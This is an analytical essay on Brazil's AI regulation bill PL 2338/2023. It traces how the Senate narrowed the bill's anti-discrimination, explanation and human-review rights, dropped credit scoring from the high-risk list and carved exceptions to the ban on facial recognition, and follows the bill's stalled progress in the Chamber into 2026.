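The concern behind the 2019 veto came up again in the debate on PL 2338/2023. Fabio Cozman, who coordinates the University of São Paulo's artificial intelligence centre, told Pesquisa FAPESP that very restrictive rules could prevent local innovation and leave Brazil importing the technology. Fernando Filgueiras, a political scientist at the Federal University of Goiás, worried that large international companies would be better prepared for possible sanctions than small and medium-sized Brazilian firms, which would fall behind. He wanted the law to come with support for research and industry.

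Bioni told the senators that regulation is compatible with innovation, which he compared to a marathon rather than a 100-metre race. Without minimum guarantees, he said, people would lose trust in economic exchanges and in the technology. In their paper, Bioni and colleagues added that a country can have both innovation and rights, and that it has to choose between innovation that strengthens democracy under the rule of law and innovation that corrodes it.

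The point about trust is plausible, but Bioni gave no evidence for it, and it doesn't really address Filgueiras's argument. If people trust AI more, every company benefits, including foreign ones, but a small Brazilian firm still has to pay for its own impact assessment. The original text offers some relief, since most systems would avoid the heaviest duties and the regulator could set different conditions for small companies and startups. Godoy noted that the European proposal, unlike the Brazilian bill, provided for a study of the effect on small and medium-sized companies. Such a study would be more useful than general claims from either side.

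The cost of human review depends largely on how many people ask for it. The CV filter rejected 700 of the 1,000 candidates. If a tenth of them requested a review and each review took fifteen minutes, the company would need 17.5 hours. At the same rates, a lender that refused a million applications a year would need 25,000 hours, or about fourteen full-time employees. A startup with a million applicants and ten staff would struggle, but a large bank could probably manage. Such a cost seems unlikely to affect inflation.

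Maranhão made a different criticism at the hearing. He thought neither bill dealt with existing obstacles to investment, such as inflexible public procurement rules, and he suggested directing public funds to computing capacity, datasets and specialist training. Congress could do all of this without taking away any of Joana's rights.

### Would a human reviewer correct the bias?

The person who reviews Joana's application may see the filter's low score first and assume it is right. The reviewer may also share the prejudices that shaped the filter. Mendes reminded the senators of Amazon's recruitment system, which discriminated by gender because it had learned from a history of hiring men for certain jobs. If the managers who had done that hiring had reviewed the rejected women's applications, the women might not have fared much better.

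The jurists anticipated that people might defer to a high-risk system. Article 20 requires those who oversee one to be able to recognise a possible tendency to trust its output automatically or too much, and to interpret that output correctly. But people can still give in to a tendency they know about. The original text doesn't require a reviewer to read the CV before seeing the score, and it lets a company appoint the manager who made the first decision to review it. It also doesn't require companies to report how often a review changes the result. Neither Bioni's testimony nor Pacheco's justification gives any data on how reviewers behave in practice.

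Carvalho's undergraduate law thesis, *Viés algorítmico e discriminação* (2020), concluded that human review was perhaps the best tool then available against algorithmic discrimination. This seems too generous. Testing and correcting the filter would do far more against discrimination. Human review raises the Black pass rate from 20% to 21% if reviewers defer to the filter in ten of the fifteen contested cases, and to 23% if they never defer.

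Human review is easier to defend as a way to expose faults. A reviewer who takes Joana's complaint seriously has to ask whether her postcode has anything to do with the job, which the filter cannot do. Several complaints about postcodes would also give the company good reason to rerun the filter without postcodes. The regulator could make reviews more reliable without a new law, because Article 32 lets it issue rules on how people exercise these rights. For example, it could require reviewers to assess a CV before seeing its score, and companies to report how many decisions they reverse.

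## What happened to these provisions in the Senate and the Chamber?

Senator Eduardo Gomes was the bill's rapporteur in the Senate and wrote four substitute versions. In the preface to *Inteligência Artificial*, a book that Bioni, Alves and colleagues (2026) edited, Pacheco recalls that the committee held another 14 public hearings with 83 speakers. According to Brasil de Fato, the committee received almost 200 amendments and approved the text after a deal between the parties. The full Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, and the Senate's record of Pacheco's bill names four senators who voted against it.

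The Senate kept the right to non-discrimination for every system, but limited most of the procedures that help people use it to high-risk systems.

| Provision | Original text (2023) | Senate text (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Every system | Every system |
| Information that AI is in use | Every system, in advance | Every system except cybersecurity and cyberdefence |
| Explanation | Every system | High-risk systems |
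| Contestation and human review | Any system, if the decision has relevant legal effects or a significant impact | High-risk systems |
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory | Optional for most systems |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | High-risk systems | High-risk systems |

Inside Global Tech's *Key Vote Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) describes a June draft that gave people rights to an explanation, contestation and human review if a system was high-risk or had relevant legal effects. Gomes narrowed these rights late in the process, removing the legal-effects condition that November. DataGuidance's summary of the December changes still mentions relevant legal effects, but Campos Thomaz's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's chart of the approved text, lists all three under Article 6 as rights concerning high-risk AI.

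### A right with narrower wording

The original Article 5 gave people a right to non-discrimination and to the correction of "direct, indirect, illegal or abusive" biases. Read literally, this covered any indirect bias. The Senate's version, which Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) reproduces, covers "unlawful or abusive" discrimination and gives a right to the correction of direct or indirect biases only if they are illegal or abusive.

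Joana's employer could use this to argue that its postcode score puts some applicants at a disadvantage but breaks no law. The Inter-American Convention should defeat that argument in a complaint about race, but not in one about age. The practical difference may be small, since the original text also let companies justify a criterion. The Senate also kept indirect discrimination among the bill's definitions. In a March 2026 note, the Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which has members from government, business, academia and civil society, called this fundamental because AI systems can have unforeseen effects.

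The Senate made two other changes to Article 5. It gave the rights to an affected "person or group", which should help an organisation that challenges a filter on behalf of everyone the filter rejected. But it dropped the word "prior" from the right to information, so Joana has a weaker claim to know about the filter before it scores her. Article 12, which contained the ban on discriminatory systems in the original text, now deals with preliminary risk assessment.

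### Joana applies for a loan

Joana should keep her rights to an explanation of the CV filter's decision, to contest it and to have a human review it, because the Senate's high-risk list has a separate item for work. This is not quite certain, because the list also takes into account how likely and severe the harm is, and leaves the details to later regulation.

Pacheco's original text listed credit scoring as high-risk, but the Senate text doesn't. If a bank's credit model turned down a loan applicant, she would still have a right not to suffer unlawful discrimination and a right to know that the bank used AI. The bill would not give her a right to learn why the model refused her, to contest the result or to have a person look at it. She would have to rely on the LGPD's weaker right to review.

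The removal of credit scoring from the list is the most serious loss for affected persons. CGI.br says that credit scores influence mortgages, insurance and even hiring. It cites work by Bianca Kremer, who spoke to the jurists in 2022, on the risk that scores based on location and postcode discriminate by race. It also notes that the credit bureau Serasa once sorted Brazilians into groups with names like "undisciplined consumers" and "excluded from the system". The committee wants Congress to put credit scoring back on the list when AI plays a decisive part in it.

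Companies may also avoid finding out whether their systems are high-risk. The original text required a preliminary assessment of every system before it went on the market. Under the Senate's Article 12, a company "may" carry one out, although DataGuidance reports that it is compulsory for generative and general-purpose AI. CGI.br calls this contradictory, because the classification determines which duties apply. It proposes changing "may" to "must" and simplifying the procedure for small companies and low-impact systems, which seems a modest burden. If an employer never classifies its filter, Joana may have to prove that it is high-risk before she can ask how it works.

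Gomes was inconsistent about the preliminary assessment in *Complementação de Voto*, the report he read to the committee on 28 November 2024. He cited its importance for classifying risk when he rejected an amendment to delete it, but in the same report he made it a good practice instead of a legal duty.

Gomes's changes to human review were less drastic. The original text let a company refuse review only if it was provably impossible. Gomes wrote that companies should implement the rights according to the state of the art and what is technically feasible, and look for effective alternatives where necessary. That probably makes refusal easier. However, he rejected a senator's proposal to take court systems off the high-risk list if people supervised them, because operators may trust the output too much to question it.

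High-risk systems still need an algorithmic impact assessment, but Gomes gave sector regulators a larger role in setting the rules and moved public participation to a later stage. A Black workers' organisation might therefore get to comment on a filter only after the filter had rejected people. Data Privacy Brasil asked the Chamber to remove the sector regulators' power to set assessment procedures.

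### The case for lighter duties

Gomes defended these changes mainly on grounds of legal certainty. A company cannot easily predict whether a court will find that a decision had "relevant legal effects", but it can check whether its system appears on a list. He also preferred to regulate more after the fact and less in advance, and cited former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's criticism of European regulation as disproportionate and static.

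This is the best argument against the original procedures. A small firm that recommends books or schedules deliveries shouldn't need staff to handle contested decisions. But the original text already limited contestation and human review to decisions that seriously affected people, which would have excluded most book recommendations. The Senate's version also offers less certainty than it appears to, because later regulation will settle what belongs on the list and most companies can skip the assessment.

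Regulating after the fact is harder to defend when the harm is discrimination, because people often can't see it. In its 2023 *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023*, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued that responsibility has to begin with a system's conception and design, or the law will endorse structural discrimination.

Industry wanted more concessions. Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill. Senator Amin, who proposed many amendments, objected that the definition of an affected person or group included even those whom a system affected neutrally or to their benefit. He has a point about the burden, because the 300 candidates who passed the CV filter could ask for explanations too, though probably few would.

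Amin also wanted a system's risk level to be set by weighing its positive and negative effects in the impact assessment. The original text required companies to record benefits, but not to offset them against harms. Under his wording, an employer could argue that its filter was lower-risk because it saved thousands of hours, even if it halved Black candidates' chances. Such offsetting makes little sense for discrimination, because the employer would get the benefit while the rejected candidates suffered the harm.

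ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute, criticised the bill's structure more broadly, saying the draft did not address competition or job creation. It proposed rebuilding the bill around competitiveness, risk control and innovation, with protection for new entrants. These changes don't require weaker rules on bias. Congress can help small firms by adjusting procedures to a company's size. The Senate text does this for explanations by letting regulators set special deadlines and simpler procedures for smaller operators.

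### Facial recognition in public security

The original text allowed police to use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual prosecution. The use also had to involve a crime with a maximum sentence above two years, a search for victims or missing people, or a crime in progress. This amounted to a moratorium until Congress passed such a law.

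The Senate text sounds stricter, because Article 13 begins by banning real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. It then makes four exceptions:

- criminal investigations and proceedings, with prior judicial authorisation, reasonable evidence against a suspect and no other means of proof, but not for minor offences;
- searches for victims and missing people, or serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
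- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, if police immediately inform a judge;
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders.

The last exception matters most for racial inequality. It covers warrant searches like Bahia's, however minor the crime, so any racial imbalance in the wanted list would carry over into the arrests. The original two-year threshold would not have solved this, since drug dealing carries a longer sentence.

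CGI.br also doubts that police can limit these systems to the permitted purposes. To find one wanted person, a camera has to scan everyone who walks past, and it has to be running already to catch a crime in progress. The committee cites CESeC figures from December 2025 of 495 active facial recognition projects and about 87 million people potentially under surveillance, up from 337 projects and 81 million in the earlier survey. It adds that officials in Buenos Aires used a system meant to find about 40,000 fugitives to obtain personal information on some 10 million people.

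The original high-risk list included all biometric identification systems, but the Senate's list does not expressly include the permitted uses, as CGI.br notes. Someone stopped by police after a false match might therefore be unable to demand an explanation under Article 6. This looks more like a drafting gap than a deliberate choice, and adding an item to Article 14 would fix it.

Campaigners had asked for much more, up to a ban, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede sought in 2022 and Tarcízio Silva wanted the jurists to debate. The campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("take my face out of your sights") joined the coalition and criminal justice groups in sending Gomes comments on his draft in May 2024 (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024). In their 2023 position paper, Bioni, Garrote and Guedes reported calls for a ban, but that doesn't show Bioni wanted one himself.

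Other senators wanted the opposite. Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting the restriction altogether, and Gomes refused because remote identification makes errors that especially affect marginalised groups. His reason applies equally to the uses the Senate allowed, such as searching for fugitives, because false matches are no less likely in those cases.

CGI.br recommends deleting all four exceptions. Its draft would still let regulators create exceptions for public security after public consultation, if a specific law governed them and a person reviewed each match. This draft is closer to the jurists' original rule than to the ban campaigners wanted.

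The campaigners did better on predictive policing. The original text treated software that estimates a person's risk of offending as high-risk, while the Senate banned systems meant to estimate that risk by assessing people's traits or past behaviour. But the Senate's high-risk list still included a provision about administrative investigations that use profiles to predict offences. CGI.br wants Congress to remove the contradiction because an agency could use that provision to avoid the ban.

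### What has Bioni said since the vote?

When the Senate text reached the Chamber, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) defended it in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, a July article for the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. They argued that the bill copied neither the European law nor Texan-style deregulation. They praised it for relying on existing sector regulators and acting mostly after the fact, and they cited Draghi, as Gomes had.

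Discrimination is a minor theme in the article. The three authors mention the risk that AI will amplify Brazil's structural inequalities. They also criticise a Goiás state law for putting developers' rights before those of the population, and cite flawed facial recognition in the state as evidence that unsuitable technology can deepen local inequality. But none of the five improvements they ask for concerns discrimination. They want shared data for training AI, a stronger role for the competition authority, money for digital literacy and data licensing, support for open systems, and regular reviews of the national AI plan.

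Some of these requests address the criticism in the 2023 paper that the bill was too defensive. Digital literacy would help people understand their rights. Shared data could help Brazilian developers train systems on Brazilian populations, though more data would not necessarily be more diverse.

The article is also in some tension with Bioni's case for workable rights at the October 2023 hearing. Bioni and colleagues now defended a system in which rights grow stronger with risk. Under it, automatic irrigation would need no explanation or impact assessment, while a system that decides who gets social assistance would face heavier requirements. Those cases are easier than credit scoring, which can exclude people from housing or insurance yet falls outside the Senate's list. Bioni did not reverse his position, since he had always supported sorting systems by risk, but the article doesn't discuss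 this gap in the Senate text.

His organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, went further that September. It proposed defining vulnerable groups as people at greater risk of disproportionate harm from AI's failures or biases, with ethnic and racial characteristics among the relevant factors. It also argued that AI needs diverse and ethically sourced data, which follows more directly from the 2023 criticism than the newspaper article does. Its redraft of Article 5 added a right to object to the use of personal data for training AI, but kept the Senate's narrower wording on discrimination. The team wrote the proposals together, and Bioni is one of three directors, so the proposals show the organisation's position more than his own.

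In the 2026 book, Bioni co-wrote a chapter on local, regional and global AI governance. Other authors wrote the chapters on human review and impact assessment.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. Canziani, who steered PL 21/2020 through the Chamber in 2021, chairs the special committee, and Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro is the rapporteur, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence*.

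The federal government supported regulation and sent Congress a related bill, PL 6.237/2025, on who should enforce the AI rules. According to CGI.br, the government wanted to fix a possible constitutional defect in the Senate's bill, which gave tasks to federal bodies even though the president had not proposed it. The government's bill would make the data protection authority responsible for general guidance and for activities without their own regulator, so complaints about a CV filter would probably go to that authority.

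By March 2026, CGI.br was asking the Chamber to give people enough time to study Ribeiro's text between its publication and the final vote. The text was still not available in June, when Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed the vote. He said that the text was still in preparation and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) also reported that Ribeiro had not finished. An agreement would matter because any changes by the deputies would send the bill back to the Senate.

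Two weeks later, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers. It includes human review of automated decisions and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). If the bill became law, it could restore some of the protection borrowers lost in the Senate, since a bank's customers are consumers. It would probably do less for job applicants.

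Ribeiro was still the rapporteur of PL 2338/2023 on 25 August 2026, during an election campaign. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that day that he was keeping the subject on his agenda.
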